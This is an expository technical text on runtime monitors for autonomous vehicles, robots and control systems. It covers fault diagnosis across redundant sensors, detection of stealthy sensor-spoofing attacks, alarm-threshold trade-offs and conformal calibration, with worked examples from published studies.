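Suppose a lidar, a radar and a camera each measure the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the monitor accepts differences of up to 2 metres. The lidar reads 40 metres, the radar 41 and the camera 52, so only the lidar and radar agree. A camera fault alone would explain this, while any other explanation needs at least two faults. The monitor can reasonably ignore the camera and keep the other two readings.

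But two sensors that fail in the same way will outvote the working one. Suppose a car has one lidar and two cameras that share the same detection software. When it approaches a billboard showing a car, both cameras report a real car and the lidar reports a flat surface, so the wrong answer wins two to one. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one cause makes several components fail together.

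Shared causes of failure can matter far more than the quality of individual sensors. If each camera fails on one trip in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on one trip in a million. If one failure in ten has a cause that affects both cameras, such as low sun or a software bug, both fail on about one trip in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

Larger systems have similar limits. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2021), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, draw on research that began in the 1960s, on computer processors that check one another. With n components, a monitor can be certain of identifying all the faulty ones only if there are at most

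(n − 1) / 2

of them. Two components are therefore not enough to identify any fault, three are enough for one fault, and five for two. Each component also needs at least as many others testing it as there are faults. Comparing a component with its own earlier outputs adds further tests, and extra tests can never reduce the number of faults that the monitor can identify.

### Comparing lists of objects

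Perception channels report lists of objects, which are harder to compare than single distances. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) designed a way to compare such lists for Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Apollo detects obstacles separately with camera, lidar and radar, then merges the three lists into a fourth.

The monitor compares any two lists only in the area that both sensors can see and that lies within 5 metres of a drivable lane. It runs three tests. The first checks that both lists contain the same number of objects. The monitor then matches each object with the nearest one in the other list, and the other two tests check that matched objects are less than 2.5 metres apart and belong to the same class. Four lists form six pairs of lists, which gives 18 tests.

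Tests this simple can point to the wrong kind of error. If the camera misses a pedestrian but reports a ghost elsewhere, the two lists are the same length, so the first test passes. The monitor then pairs the ghost with the real pedestrian and would probably record one misplaced object instead of a miss and a ghost.

Three of the six pairs also include the merged list, which is not independent evidence. If a lidar error carries over into the merged list, the lidar list and the merged list will match because they contain the same error.

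### Diagnostic graphs

Antonante and colleagues organise the tests in a diagnostic graph. Each possible fault and each test has a node, and lines connect each test to the faults that could make it fail. Further nodes hold background knowledge, such as the rule that a module must be faulty if its output is wrong. The graph treats modules and outputs separately because a car in traffic has to identify which output is unreliable, while an engineer or accident investigator wants to know which module failed.

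The simplest way to use the graph is to search for the smallest set of faults that explains the test results. In the distance example, the two tests that involve the camera fail, and a camera fault alone explains both failures. The number of simultaneous faults this method is guaranteed to identify depends on how reliable the tests are. For the Apollo graph, which has 16 possible faults, the numbers are as follows.

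| Behaviour of each test | Faults it can always identify |
|---|---|
| Fails whenever any fault it covers is present | 5 |
| Same, but may pass if all the faults it covers are present | 3 |
| Never fails without a fault, but may miss any fault | 0 |

The second row allows for common-cause failures, since two detectors that make the same mistake will agree. The third row describes the tests that are easiest to build, and Antonante and colleagues assumed it in their experiments. A zero here means the method has no guarantee, although it may still be right most of the time.

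A probabilistic version also allows for tests that fail without a fault. Suppose a test detects a given fault with probability p_d and raises a false alarm about that fault with probability p_a. The chance that the test passes is then the product, over all the faults it covers, of 1 − p_d for each fault that is present and 1 − p_a for each that is absent. With p_d = 0.9 and p_a = 0.02, a test that compares lidar and camera passes 96 percent of the time when both work (0.98 × 0.98) and 10 percent of the time when only one does (0.1 × 0.98).

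The monitor combines these figures with the frequency of each fault to find the most probable set of faults. Suppose each of the three distance sensors is faulty 5 percent of the time. Given the test results in the example, the probability that only the camera is faulty is about 95 percent. The next most likely explanation, at 3.5 percent, is that every sensor works and both failed tests were false alarms. There is only a 0.05 percent probability that the lidar and radar are both wrong and the camera is right.

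That last figure is much too low if the lidar and radar can fail in the same way. The product gives their test a 1 percent chance of passing when both are faulty, but sensors with the same error agree, so the test passes. If the two failed in the same way 1 percent of the time while the camera worked, the probability that they were the faulty sensors would be about 18 percent. Engineers can add a shared cause to the graph as a separate fault, but only if they have anticipated it.

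Antonante and colleagues also tried graph neural networks, which pass numerical messages between connected nodes and learn from labelled examples to predict directly which faults are present.

### Results with Apollo

The team ran Apollo in a driving simulator in ten difficult scenarios, including an overturned truck across the lane, a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck, and two turkeys walking into the road. They varied the time of day and the weather. The monitor ran its tests every 0.3 seconds, and the simulator supplied the true positions of all objects. The test set was 165 of the 1,650 snapshots. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements about whether each possible fault was present.

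| Method | All faults | Outputs | Modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic graph | 93.3 | 96.7 | 83.0 |
| Best graph neural network | 92.8 | 96.5 | 82.0 |
| Fixed ranking of components | 92.4 | 94.6 | 85.6 |
| Smallest set of faults | 91.1 | 93.7 | 83.2 |
| Every fault that a failed test covers | 84.8 | 89.1 | 72.1 |

The fixed ranking, a simple rule used for comparison, ranks the radar as most reliable, then the merged list, the lidar and the camera. It attributes each failed test to the less reliable of the two components. Out of 2,640 judgements, the probabilistic graph got only 24 more right than this rule, and the rule was better at identifying faulty modules. But a fixed ranking always picks the wrong component when the radar is at fault.

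These percentages also make the methods look better than they are, because they count every case where a fault was absent and the method correctly didn't report it. When the probabilistic graph reported a fault, it was right 85 percent of the time, but it found only 67 percent of the faults that were present. Linking two successive snapshots mainly reduced false alarms about outputs. With this change, the best method's reports of output faults were right about 97 percent of the time, up from about 90 percent.

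The probabilistic graph was worse at the easier task of deciding whether anything was wrong. It was right in 77 percent of snapshots, compared with 89 percent for the simple rule of raising an alarm whenever any test fails. The graph did worse because it sometimes classified a failed test as a false alarm. A car could therefore use the simple rule to raise the alarm and the graph to find the cause.

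Antonante and colleagues also derive a bound on future mistakes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected number of wrong judgements per snapshot is at most

average in the sample + N √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) ),

where N is the number of possible faults and m the number of snapshots in the sample. The probabilistic graph averaged about 1.1 mistakes per snapshot. With 16 faults, 165 snapshots and δ = 0.05, the second term adds 1.7, so the bound is about 2.8. It holds only for independent snapshots from the same conditions as future driving. Snapshots taken 0.3 seconds apart in the same scenario are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

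Another scenario, in which a deer crosses the road, was new to the monitor. In ten runs, the first alarm came on average 7.5 seconds before the collision, and at its speed the car would have needed about one second to stop. There were no false alarms. At first the radar detected the deer and the camera did not, so the test comparing them failed. Then the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. The lidar and camera both missed it, so their lists of objects agreed and the alarm stopped while the deer was still on the road. To fix this, Antonante and colleagues suggest that the test could take into account that an object which has left one sensor's view has probably not disappeared.

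### Testing outputs against common sense

A monitor can sometimes identify a faulty component without a second channel, when the component's output is absurd by itself. Gilpin (2020), in *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, calls a program that makes this judgement a reasonableness monitor. The monitor translates the output into a symbolic statement with an actor, an action and sometimes an object. It then assigns the action to a basic type, such as moving or grasping, and looks up the actor in ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. Each type of action has rules about what can perform it. "A mailbox crosses the street" breaks the rule that only people, animals and vehicles move by themselves. If the statement adds "in a hurricane", the monitor accepts it, because a hurricane can move a mailbox.

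For driving decisions, a script extracted 221 candidate rules from the Massachusetts driver's handbook, and Gilpin kept 90 of them. The monitor correctly judged all 24 test cases, which covered every combination of four traffic-light states, three vehicle actions and the presence or absence of a pedestrian. Gilpin acknowledges that a perfect score is unsurprising with so few combinations.

Gilpin's larger system, called anomaly detection through explanations, places a reasonableness monitor around each subsystem. Each monitor gives a verdict with reasons, and a synthesizer program reconciles the verdicts. When verdicts conflict, the synthesizer uses a ranked list of goals: the passenger's safety, the passenger's feeling of safety, comfort and efficiency. Gilpin implemented only the first goal, with rules that treat any large, moving object near the car as a threat and give precedence to a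 subsystem whose report of a threat is well supported.

Gilpin's *System-wide Monitoring for Anomaly Detection* applied this to a simulation of the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The vision system's label for the pedestrian kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. The vision system's monitor flagged this as unreasonable and recommended giving the output less weight. The lidar detected a large moving object, and its monitor accepted that reading. The synthesizer therefore relied on the lidar and recommended veering and slowing down, and its explanation cited the inconsistent labels and the approaching object. Although the labels were inconsistent, all three referred to the same place, so something was clearly there.

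The simulation covered one scenario, repeated three times. Gilpin supplied the changing labels by hand and, because the simulator could not represent the pedestrian's bicycle, adjusted the lidar data to include it. The rules produced a sensible conclusion from these inputs, but this is little evidence of how well they would work on the output of a real perception system.

A larger test used 18,538 labelled objects from nuScenes. Gilpin corrupted about half of the objects in each frame, either by swapping the label or by changing the size within a plausible range. For example, the monitor flagged a pedestrian labelled "traffic cone" as too tall for a cone. The table gives the results as percentages of all objects.

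| Method | Correct | False alarms | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No synthesizer | 85.6 | 7.1 | 7.3 |
| Always prefer one subsystem | 88.9 | 7.9 | 3.2 |
| Prefer reports of threats | 93.5 | 4.8 | 1.7 |

The synthesizer removed most of the missed errors. But the system rejected roughly one sound object in ten, since false alarms occurred on 4.8 percent of all objects and only about half of the objects were sound. The errors were also artificial. Gilpin looked for existing driving data with failures across several subsystems but found none.

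This approach lets an engineer trace each verdict to a particular rule and challenge it. The disadvantage is that people have to write the rules and rank the goals. Gilpin's list, for instance, has no separate goal for the safety of people outside the car.

### Learning from a series of alarms

The methods so far use data from one or two moments at a time. A monitor can also update the probability that each sensor is at fault with every new alarm. Suppose each check has a 70 percent chance of detecting an attack and a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm when there is none. If the initial probability of an attack on a sensor is 1 percent, one alarm raises it to 12 percent, a second to 66 percent and a third to 97 percent.

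This calculation assumes that alarms are independent, but a cumulative sum that has just exceeded its threshold is likely to exceed it again soon. Three alarms in a row are therefore weaker evidence than three independent alarms would be. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) accounts for this by making the probability of each alarm depend on whether there was one at the previous step.

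A sensor can contribute to several estimates, so the combination of estimates that trigger alarms can help identify the faulty sensor. In one simulation, a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. A wheel encoder and a camera both contribute to the estimate of the cart's position, while the encoder and an inertial unit contribute to the estimate of its speed. An alarm about position alone suggests a camera fault. Alarms about both position and speed suggest an encoder fault, because only the encoder contributes to both. Once confidence in the diagnosis is high enough, the monitor disables the suspect sensor and recalculates recent estimates without it.

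Andersson and Dán ran 50 simulations of each attack. In the longer attacks, the pole fell in all 50 runs with every comparison method, but much less often with theirs. Most of the other methods reduced the influence of suspicious readings, and one ignored all sensors during an alarm, so they all had to rely on predictions that drifted as the attack continued. A monitor that removes only the compromised sensor can still use the other sensors to correct its estimates.

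### Moving on purpose to expose a false reading

Different faults can produce the same alarms for a while. In one simulation, an attacker falsified the encoder's readings and later the inertial unit's as well. After the encoder attack ended, the attack on the inertial unit kept triggering speed alarms, and the monitor continued to flag the encoder as possibly faulty.

To settle such cases, Andersson and Dán let the controller make a deliberate movement, called a probe. The monitor calculates one estimate with the suspect sensor and one without it, and predicts the next sensor readings from each. It then chooses the push on the cart that makes the two predictions differ most while keeping the system safe whichever estimate is right. The readings after the push show which prediction was better. With probing, the monitor cleared the encoder sooner and the pole fell less often, especially when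 the attacker falsified several sensors.

Probing works here because the effect of a push depends on the pole's angle, and the two estimates of that angle may differ. In a linear system, a known push changes both predictions by the same amount, so it can't show which estimate is right.

Tian, Li and Zhong (2026), in *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems*, found a way to probe a linear system when an attacker replaces the real sensor readings with simulated ones. The attacker knows how a drone moves, how its controller works and where the alarm threshold lies, but does not know about the extra movements that the probe adds. These movements take the drone slightly off course, while the falsified sensors report the course it would have followed without them.

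The monitor uses trusted sensors to calculate the range of states the drone could be in, and from this the range of readings each suspect sensor could give if it had not been attacked. A reading outside that range reveals an attack. In simulation, probing exposed false satellite positions after 1.7 seconds and false lidar readings after 4.6 seconds, neither of which had raised an alarm before. A stronger attack took 0.7 and 1.4 seconds to expose.

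Test signals still give no further advantage against an all-knowing attacker, as Pasqualetti and colleagues showed. An attacker who can predict or observe the signals can include the resulting movement in the false readings. An attacker who adds an offset to the real readings doesn't need to know about the signals, because the real readings already contain that movement.

The method also needs sensors that the attacker has not compromised, here the inertial unit and the barometer. The simulated inertial unit reports velocity with a fixed level of noise. A real one measures acceleration, and the velocity calculated from it drifts over time, so correct readings would vary more and a false one would be harder to detect.

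Every probe moves the vehicle off the path its controller would otherwise choose. Andersson and Dán therefore probe only when the probability that a sensor is compromised lies between 50 and 59 percent. When they tuned these limits on runs without attacks, the monitor never probed, presumably because probing has only drawbacks when every sensor is sound. Tian and colleagues allowed extra accelerations of up to 2 metres per second squared in each direction. A drone in open air has room for that, but a car that accelerated sideways at this rate for one second would move a metre, enough to leave its lane on many roads.

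## Setting the alarm threshold

A monitor that detects 99 percent of false tracks and flags only 5 percent of sound ones, roughly what Man and colleagues reported for PercepGuard, looks accurate. On the road, nearly all of its alarms would be false, because nearly all tracks are sound. Suppose attackers falsify one track in a million. Out of a million tracks, the monitor then raises about one true alarm and 50,000 false ones. In general, if a share π of tracks is false, the detection rate is d and the false alarm rate is f, then

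share of alarms that are true = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Raising the detection rate d to 100 percent would barely change the share of alarms that are true, while lowering the false-alarm rate f to one in a million would raise that share to about half. Ignoring the base rate π is the base-rate fallacy.

The rate of one falsified track in a million is an assumption, since nobody knows how often attackers will falsify tracks. A monitor can also catch ordinary detector mistakes, which are presumably more common. If one track in 1,000 has a wrong label and the monitor catches these as reliably as attacks, about one alarm in 50 is correct. That is much better, but a car still could not brake hard at every alarm.

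### Time between false alarms

A false alarm rate per test means little without knowing how often the test runs. At ten tests a second, a 5 percent rate produces a false alarm every two seconds on average. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, therefore measure the average time between false alarms, which they consider easier for an operator to interpret than a probability.

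A reasonable target for a car might be one false alarm per 1,000 hours, or nearly three years for someone who drives an hour a day. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis that each drive ten hours a day would still have ten false alarms daily. In 1,000 hours, a monitor that runs ten tests a second runs 36 million of them. If the tests are independent, the false alarm rate per test must be about

1 / 36,000,000 ≈ 3 in 100 million.

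With 20 tracks in view and a separate test for each, it must be 20 times lower still.

In the chi-squared test on the GPS reading, a threshold of 3.84 gave a false alarm rate of 5 percent. Lowering the rate to 3 in 100 million would require a threshold of about 31. The residual that triggers an alarm would then grow from 1 metre to 2.8 metres, which seems a modest increase. But this calculation assumes Gaussian noise, and real sensors produce extreme errors more often than a Gaussian distribution predicts, so the actual false alarm rate at that threshold could be far higher.

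Waiting for several alarms in a row prevents fewer false alarms than it would if the tests were independent, because whatever caused the first one, such as an unusual vehicle or a gust of wind, is usually still there a tenth of a second later. If each test had an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of six in a row would be 0.05⁶, or 1.6 in 100 million, which would meet the target with half a second of extra delay. If each false alarm instead has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another, the chance of six in a row is 0.05 × 0.9⁵, or about 3 percent.

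Correlation can also make the target easier to meet. In the same example, false alarms come in runs of ten on average, so a 5 percent rate produces one run every 20 seconds instead of a separate alarm every two. If each run counts as one false alarm, the monitor can meet the target with a rate of about 3 in 10 million per test. An engineer therefore needs to know how long the runs last to convert a published rate per frame into alarms per hour.

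### Weighing false alarms against misses and delay

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the monitor misses more inconsistencies and takes longer to detect the rest. In the GPS example, the cumulative sum had a threshold of 2 metres and detected a steady error of 0.9 metres at the sixth reading. With a threshold of 4 metres, it would need 11 readings, and a vehicle at motorway speed would travel 15 metres in the extra half second. The same error would no longer cause an alarm if it lasted less than a second. But false alarms would be much rarer. If the noise is independent from one reading to the next, each equal increase in the threshold multiplies the time between false alarms by roughly the same factor.

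To choose among these errors, the engineer has to compare their costs. Let p be the probability that the discrepancy is real, H the harm that a response would then prevent, and F the harm that the response would cause if the input were sound. Responding is worthwhile when pH exceeds (1 − p)F, that is, when

p > F / (F + H).

If H is 99 times F, the car should respond once p exceeds 1 percent. If one track in a million is false, the evidence must raise the odds about 10,000-fold to reach that threshold. When a test that detects 99 percent of false tracks and wrongly flags 5 percent of real ones raises an alarm, the odds increase by a factor of 0.99/0.05, or about 20. If the alarms are independent, four are enough, while three fall slightly short.

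This rule covers a single decision and ignores the harm that builds up while the monitor waits. Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, include that harm. They choose the threshold that minimises

The total cost of an alarm threshold is the cost of a false alarm multiplied by the false alarm rate and the number of time steps, plus the damage from the start of the attack until the alarm.

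One way to set the threshold is to assume that the attacker knows it, starts at the most damaging moment and continues until the alarm. For each threshold, the defender works out the worst starting time and the resulting loss, then picks the threshold with the smallest loss.

The formula assumes that one attack will happen in the period under study, so it doesn't include the probability of an attack. That may suit a water utility preparing for sabotage. A car may never face an attack, so its designers need to multiply the damage term by the expected number of attacks and faults, or the threshold will be far too low.

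### Speed, distance and response

The best threshold depends on the situation. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a fixed threshold strict enough for critical periods causes false alarms the rest of the time. They instead lower the threshold when an attack would do the most damage and raise it when little is at stake, and they penalize each change so that the threshold does not change constantly. In simulations of a water network, where disruption matters most when demand is high, this reduced total losses compared with the best fixed threshold.

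The time a car has to collect evidence depends on its speed and its distance from the object ahead. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs v²/16 metres to stop from v metres per second. The table shows how long the car can wait before it has to brake for a stationary object, and how many tests the monitor can run in that time at ten per second.

| Speed | Distance to object | Time before braking | Tests |
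|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 100 m | 9.4 s | 93 |
| 30 m/s | 100 m | 1.5 s | 14 |
| 30 m/s | 60 m | 0.1 s | 1 |

In the first case, the monitor can use a high threshold and let small discrepancies add up. In the last case, it has to decide from a single test whether the object is a ghost. Higher speed increases the damage both from a late alarm and from braking without cause in front of other traffic, so higher speed alone does not call for a lower threshold.

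The response that follows an alarm matters at least as much. Suppose a real fault occurs once per 10,000 hours, an unnecessary emergency stop costs 1 unit of harm, and unnecessarily easing off the accelerator costs 0.1. For three thresholds with the following invented properties, the total harm per 1,000 hours would be:

| Threshold | False alarms per 1,000 hours | Harm per fault | Total with emergency stop | Total with easing off |
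|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | 100 | 40 | 13 |
| Medium | 3 | 200 | 23 | 20.3 |
| High | 0.3 | 600 | 60.3 | 60.0 |

The medium threshold is best for the emergency stop and the low one for easing off. The example overstates the benefit of easing off, which would prevent less harm when the danger is close. If the car instead responds to an alarm by ignoring the object, a false alarm could kill a pedestrian, so that response needs a much higher threshold than the other two. A single monitor may therefore need a different threshold for each response.

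If the alarm threshold depends on speed, an attacker who can falsify the speed sensor's readings can make the monitor use the more lenient setting.

### An attacker who stays below the threshold

An adaptive attacker can change the detection rate, which the calculations so far treat as a property of the monitor. Urbina and colleagues assume an attacker who has taken over a sensor or an actuator (a device such as a pump that acts on the process) and knows the physical model, the test and the threshold. The attacker falsifies the signal as much as possible without triggering the alarm. If the engineer lowers the threshold, the attacker falsifies the signal less. The detection rate is zero at every threshold, so the usual graph of detections against false alarms cannot show which monitor is better.

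The attacker still pays a price for staying undetected, because the false signal has to follow the physical model closely. Urbina and colleagues therefore compare monitors by the harm that such an attacker can do. They plot two quantities for each threshold:

- The vertical axis shows the largest deviation that an undetected attack can cause per unit of time, such as the fall in a tank's pH per minute.
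- The horizontal axis shows the expected time between false alarms, which they estimate by dividing the duration of an attack-free recording by the number of alarms in it.

If one monitor's curve lies below another's, it allows less harm for the same frequency of false alarms.

The method was first tested on a room-sized water treatment plant. In one stage, a controller turns on an acid pump when the pH rises above 7.05 and turns it off when the pH falls below 6.95. A pH below 5 would damage the filter membranes and pipes. In a simple attack, a false high reading kept the pump running, and both a stateless test and a cumulative sum detected it. In another attack, the pump kept running after commands to stop but reported that it had stopped, and only the cumulative sum raised an alarm. The cumulative sum also detected several random attacks, so it would have received a perfect score in a conventional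 evaluation.

The adaptive attacker did much better. When the monitor used a linear model of the process, the attacker could push the pH below 5 in less than three minutes without an alarm. With a more detailed nonlinear model, this took more than five minutes. No model prevented the damage if the attack went on long enough, but the extra minutes could give an operator time to notice something else wrong.

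Another stage has a water tank that overflows at 1.1 metres. The controller closes the inlet when the sensor reports 0.8 metres, so the attacker makes the reported level rise more slowly than the real one until the gap reaches 0.3 metres. Here the model follows directly from conservation of mass:

next level = current level + (inflow − outflow) / base area of the tank,

with both flows measured over one second. Urbina and colleagues ran 20 undetected attacks of about 40 minutes each. With the stateless test, the attacker could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms became very frequent. The cumulative sum prevented a spill with a false alarm every 170 minutes on average. That estimate comes from eight hours of normal operation, which implies only about three false alarms, so the true interval could be quite different. It might be acceptable in a staffed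 plant but would be far too short for a car that brakes at every alarm.

The cumulative sum does better because an attacker can use up its threshold only once, as in the earlier GPS example, and must then keep each reading's difference from its prediction within the allowance for normal noise. A stateless test lets every reading differ from its prediction by the full threshold.

The same result held for recordings from a large American water utility with more than 100 controllers. Modelling two strongly correlated signals together limited the attacker further if only one of them was false. In power grid simulations, the stateless test did better only at thresholds so low that false alarms came every few seconds.

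The grid simulations also showed that the harm depends on the control system. When the attacker manipulated an actuator, a controller that responded only to the current error left the frequency wrong. One that also added up past errors brought it back to 60 hertz, although the temporary deviation could be large. Adding up past errors did not help against false sensor readings, because the controller then corrected towards the wrong value.

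The graph's two axes, false alarms and harm from an attack, are best measured with different data. Real operating data gives the best estimate of false alarms, but researchers can't attack a working utility to measure the harm. They can simulate any attack, but the noise in a simulation is less realistic. The graph may also understate the harm, because it assumes the attacker chooses the best move one step at a time, and an attacker who planned further ahead might do more.

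Later work continued to compare detectors at equal false alarm rates. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) describes how to tune a cumulative sum test and a chi-squared test to the same rate, then compares how far an attack can distort the estimated state without triggering each one.

A cumulative sum ignores the sign of the residuals and responds only when large ones build up, so it can miss an attack that gives the residuals a regular pattern. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) adds two tests of whether the residuals look random. In simulations of a ground robot with a falsified speed sensor, two attacks with regular patterns each set off one of these tests in more than 99 percent of cases, while the cumulative sum raised alarms in at most 20 percent. A third attack passed both randomness tests but triggered the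 cumulative sum, so the randomness tests work best alongside the cumulative sum.

Another option is to change the threshold at random from one period to the next, as *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) proposes. Some periods then have few false alarms, while in others only small false signals go undetected. An attacker who doesn't know the current threshold must either keep the false signal small or risk an alarm.

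### Calibrating on sound runs

Conformal calibration sets a threshold from recorded data without assuming that the noise is Gaussian. The engineer records n runs with sound input and notes the highest score that the monitor gives in each. To keep the chance of a false alarm in a new run at or below α, the engineer sorts these n values from smallest to largest and uses as the threshold the one at position

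k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 runs and α = 0.05, k is 95, so the threshold is the 95th-lowest recorded score. A new sound run is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 runs, so it has at most a 5 in 100 chance of scoring above that threshold. With 19 runs, k is 19 and the threshold is the highest recorded score, as in the surgical robot detector of Huang and colleagues. With fewer than 19 runs, k exceeds n and no finite threshold can guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 5 percent.

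A stricter false-alarm target needs more data. If a car makes one-hour trips and may raise a false alarm on one trip in 1,000, the team needs at least 999 fault-free trips. With ten-minute trips and the same number of false alarms per hour, it needs at least 5,999. Both minimums amount to about 1,000 hours of driving. With only the minimum number of trips, the threshold is the highest score recorded, so a single undetected fault could set it too high.

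The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets the team might have recorded. With 19 runs, there is a 14 percent chance (0.9¹⁹) that the threshold will cause false alarms in more than 10 percent of future runs.

The "equally likely to rank anywhere" step requires the calibration runs and the new run to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Successive measurements from one machine don't meet this condition. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) shows the effect with a monitor that checks predictions of how long an aircraft engine will last. The monitor compares each prediction with the engine's recent history, since the remaining life should not rise or fall faster than the engine runs. Each prediction uses a window of 30 operating cycles, and successive windows share 29 cycles.

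When Arunkumar and colleagues treated the windows as exchangeable and aimed for 5 percent false alarms, the monitor flagged 14 percent of sound windows. This happened partly because the monitor leaves rejected predictions out of its history. After one false alarm, it compares the next prediction with older data, which makes another false alarm more likely. Using each engine's entire history as one calibration example lowered the false alarm rate to 2.7 percent. But the 5 percent limit applies to the average across engines, so one unusual engine could still cause many more alarms.

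Robot monitors have a similar difficulty when the threshold changes during a task. An engineer may set a separate threshold for each moment because a robot's scores normally rise when it grasps an object. If each moment has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one during the run is higher. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) compared separate thresholds with a band calibrated on whole runs. For one robot control model, separate thresholds produced the first alarm after 15 percent of a failed run on average, compared with 45 percent for the band, counting a missed failure as 100 percent. But separate thresholds had a balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages of failed and successful runs classified correctly, of 62 percent, compared with 74 percent for the band.

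Even when the threshold is calibrated on whole runs, the guarantee holds only if future runs resemble the recorded ones. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) limits the chance of a false alarm at any point in a run, but only when conditions stay the same. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists wear, sensor drift, different operators and a changed environment as reasons conditions may differ. A car monitor calibrated in summer would lose the guarantee at the first snowfall.

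Studies differ on how well thresholds transfer to conditions outside the calibration runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) reports that scores in successful runs looked much the same on new tasks as on the calibration tasks, so the thresholds seemed to transfer. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) reports that thresholds calibrated on whole runs gave false alarms in 13 to 16 percent of successful runs, averaged over target rates of only 1 to 10 percent. Most of the test runs used altered objects or positions that were absent from the calibration runs. The team had also trained part of the monitor on the calibration runs, which violates the conditions of the formal guarantee. Two real robot tasks had only ten calibration runs each, enough to guarantee a false alarm rate of 10 percent but no lower.

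Conformal calibration on sound data limits false alarms. An attacker deliberately breaks its assumption, but this does not affect the limit, which applies only to sound runs. More importantly, the calibration provides no guarantee about misses, since even a monitor that never raised an alarm would meet the limit on false alarms.

### Requiring both scores or either

An engineer with two tests can set the alarm to go off when both exceed their thresholds or when either does. If each test has a 99 percent detection rate and a 5 percent false alarm rate, and their errors are independent, requiring both gives 98 percent detection and 0.25 percent false alarms. Accepting either gives 99.99 percent detection but nearly 10 percent false alarms.

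Römer and colleagues compared the two rules in FIPER, a monitor that predicts when a robot will fail at a task. FIPER uses two scores and adds up each one over a short window. The first measures how unfamiliar the camera images are. The second measures the entropy of the many possible next movements that the robot's control model generates from the same image. Entropy is low when the movements fall into a few clear groups, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, and high when they follow no clear pattern. The results are averages over three simulated tasks and two with real robots.

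| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures detected | False alarms | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | Constant | 59% | 13% | 45% of maximum run length |
| Both scores | Separate for each moment | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either score | Constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either score | Separate for each moment | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The monitor in the last row raises an alarm at the start of almost every run. The middle rows are a fairer comparison because their monitors detect about the same share of failures. In those rows, requiring both scores to trigger an alarm causes many fewer false alarms but delays detection. Römer and colleagues prefer that rule in general, since a robot can often cope with an unfamiliar scene, but they recommend letting either score trigger an alarm when a failure could injure someone or damage expensive equipment.

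Liu and colleagues reached the opposite result with ReAP, which combines a score for the current image with one for the predicted result of the robot's next action. Raising an alarm when either score indicated a failure did better than requiring both in all four of their simulated settings, on a measure that rewards early detection and penalises false alarms. In one set of 150 runs, 75 of which failed, the either-score rule caught 62 failures with 21 false alarms, while requiring both scores caught 41 failures with 6 false alarms.

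The scores probably explain the difference. ReAP learns from failed runs as well as successful ones, so each of its scores is already fairly specific to failure, and each detects failures that the other misses. FIPER learns only from successful runs, and each of its scores also rises in harmless situations. The rules also differ slightly. FIPER's two scores must be high at the same moment, while ReAP's may exceed their thresholds at different times in the run.

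The conformal guarantee also depends on whether an alarm requires both scores to cross their thresholds or just one. If each score has at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm per run, requiring both keeps the total at or below 5 percent, while accepting either can raise it to 10 percent. Calibrating each score to 2.5 percent restores the 5 percent limit but makes both scores less sensitive.

Neither FIPER nor ReAP checks physical consistency, and neither experiment included an attacker. Requiring both scores also helps an adaptive attacker. If a monitor rejects a lidar object only when both its shadow and its motion are wrong, the attacker needs to get only one of them right.

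### Verifiable, tolerant and sensitive

Better tests can reduce false alarms and misses together, but they usually need more complex software, which is harder to prove correct. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, argue that a conventional monitor for a self-driving car cannot have all three of the properties it needs:

- A verifiable monitor is simple enough for engineers to prove that its code is correct.
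- A tolerant monitor intervenes only when the planned action is dangerous.
- A sensitive monitor prevents accidents across a wide range of normal conditions.

To be both sensitive and tolerant, a monitor has to intervene when there is real danger and ignore harmless readings. In snow, for example, a lidar records echoes from nearby flakes. If the monitor stops the car for a few close points, snow will trigger it, but if it requires many, it may miss a motorcycle. Software that distinguishes snow from obstacles would solve this but would make the monitor harder to verify, and using camera images would require a neural network.

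Jackson and colleagues base this argument on experience with perception software and don't present it as a theorem. It also applies to monitors that have to guarantee safety by themselves. A simple speed limit for pedestrians can be verifiable, fairly tolerant and useful even though it misses most dangers.

Their way out is to let the complex software search for evidence and have the monitor only check it. The main controller filters out the snow, then assembles a certificate, a selection of the original lidar points that supports the claim that the road ahead is clear. The lidar signs its readings digitally, so the controller can leave points out but cannot invent them. The monitor makes three checks:

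1. Every point lies beyond the car's stopping distance.
2. The points extend across the full width and height of the lane.
3. The gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than a set limit.

If the points are dense enough, no obstacle wider and taller than the gaps between them can be within the stopping distance, because it would have blocked some of the beams. If the controller mistakes a real obstacle for snow and removes it, the monitor rejects the certificate because of the hole this leaves.

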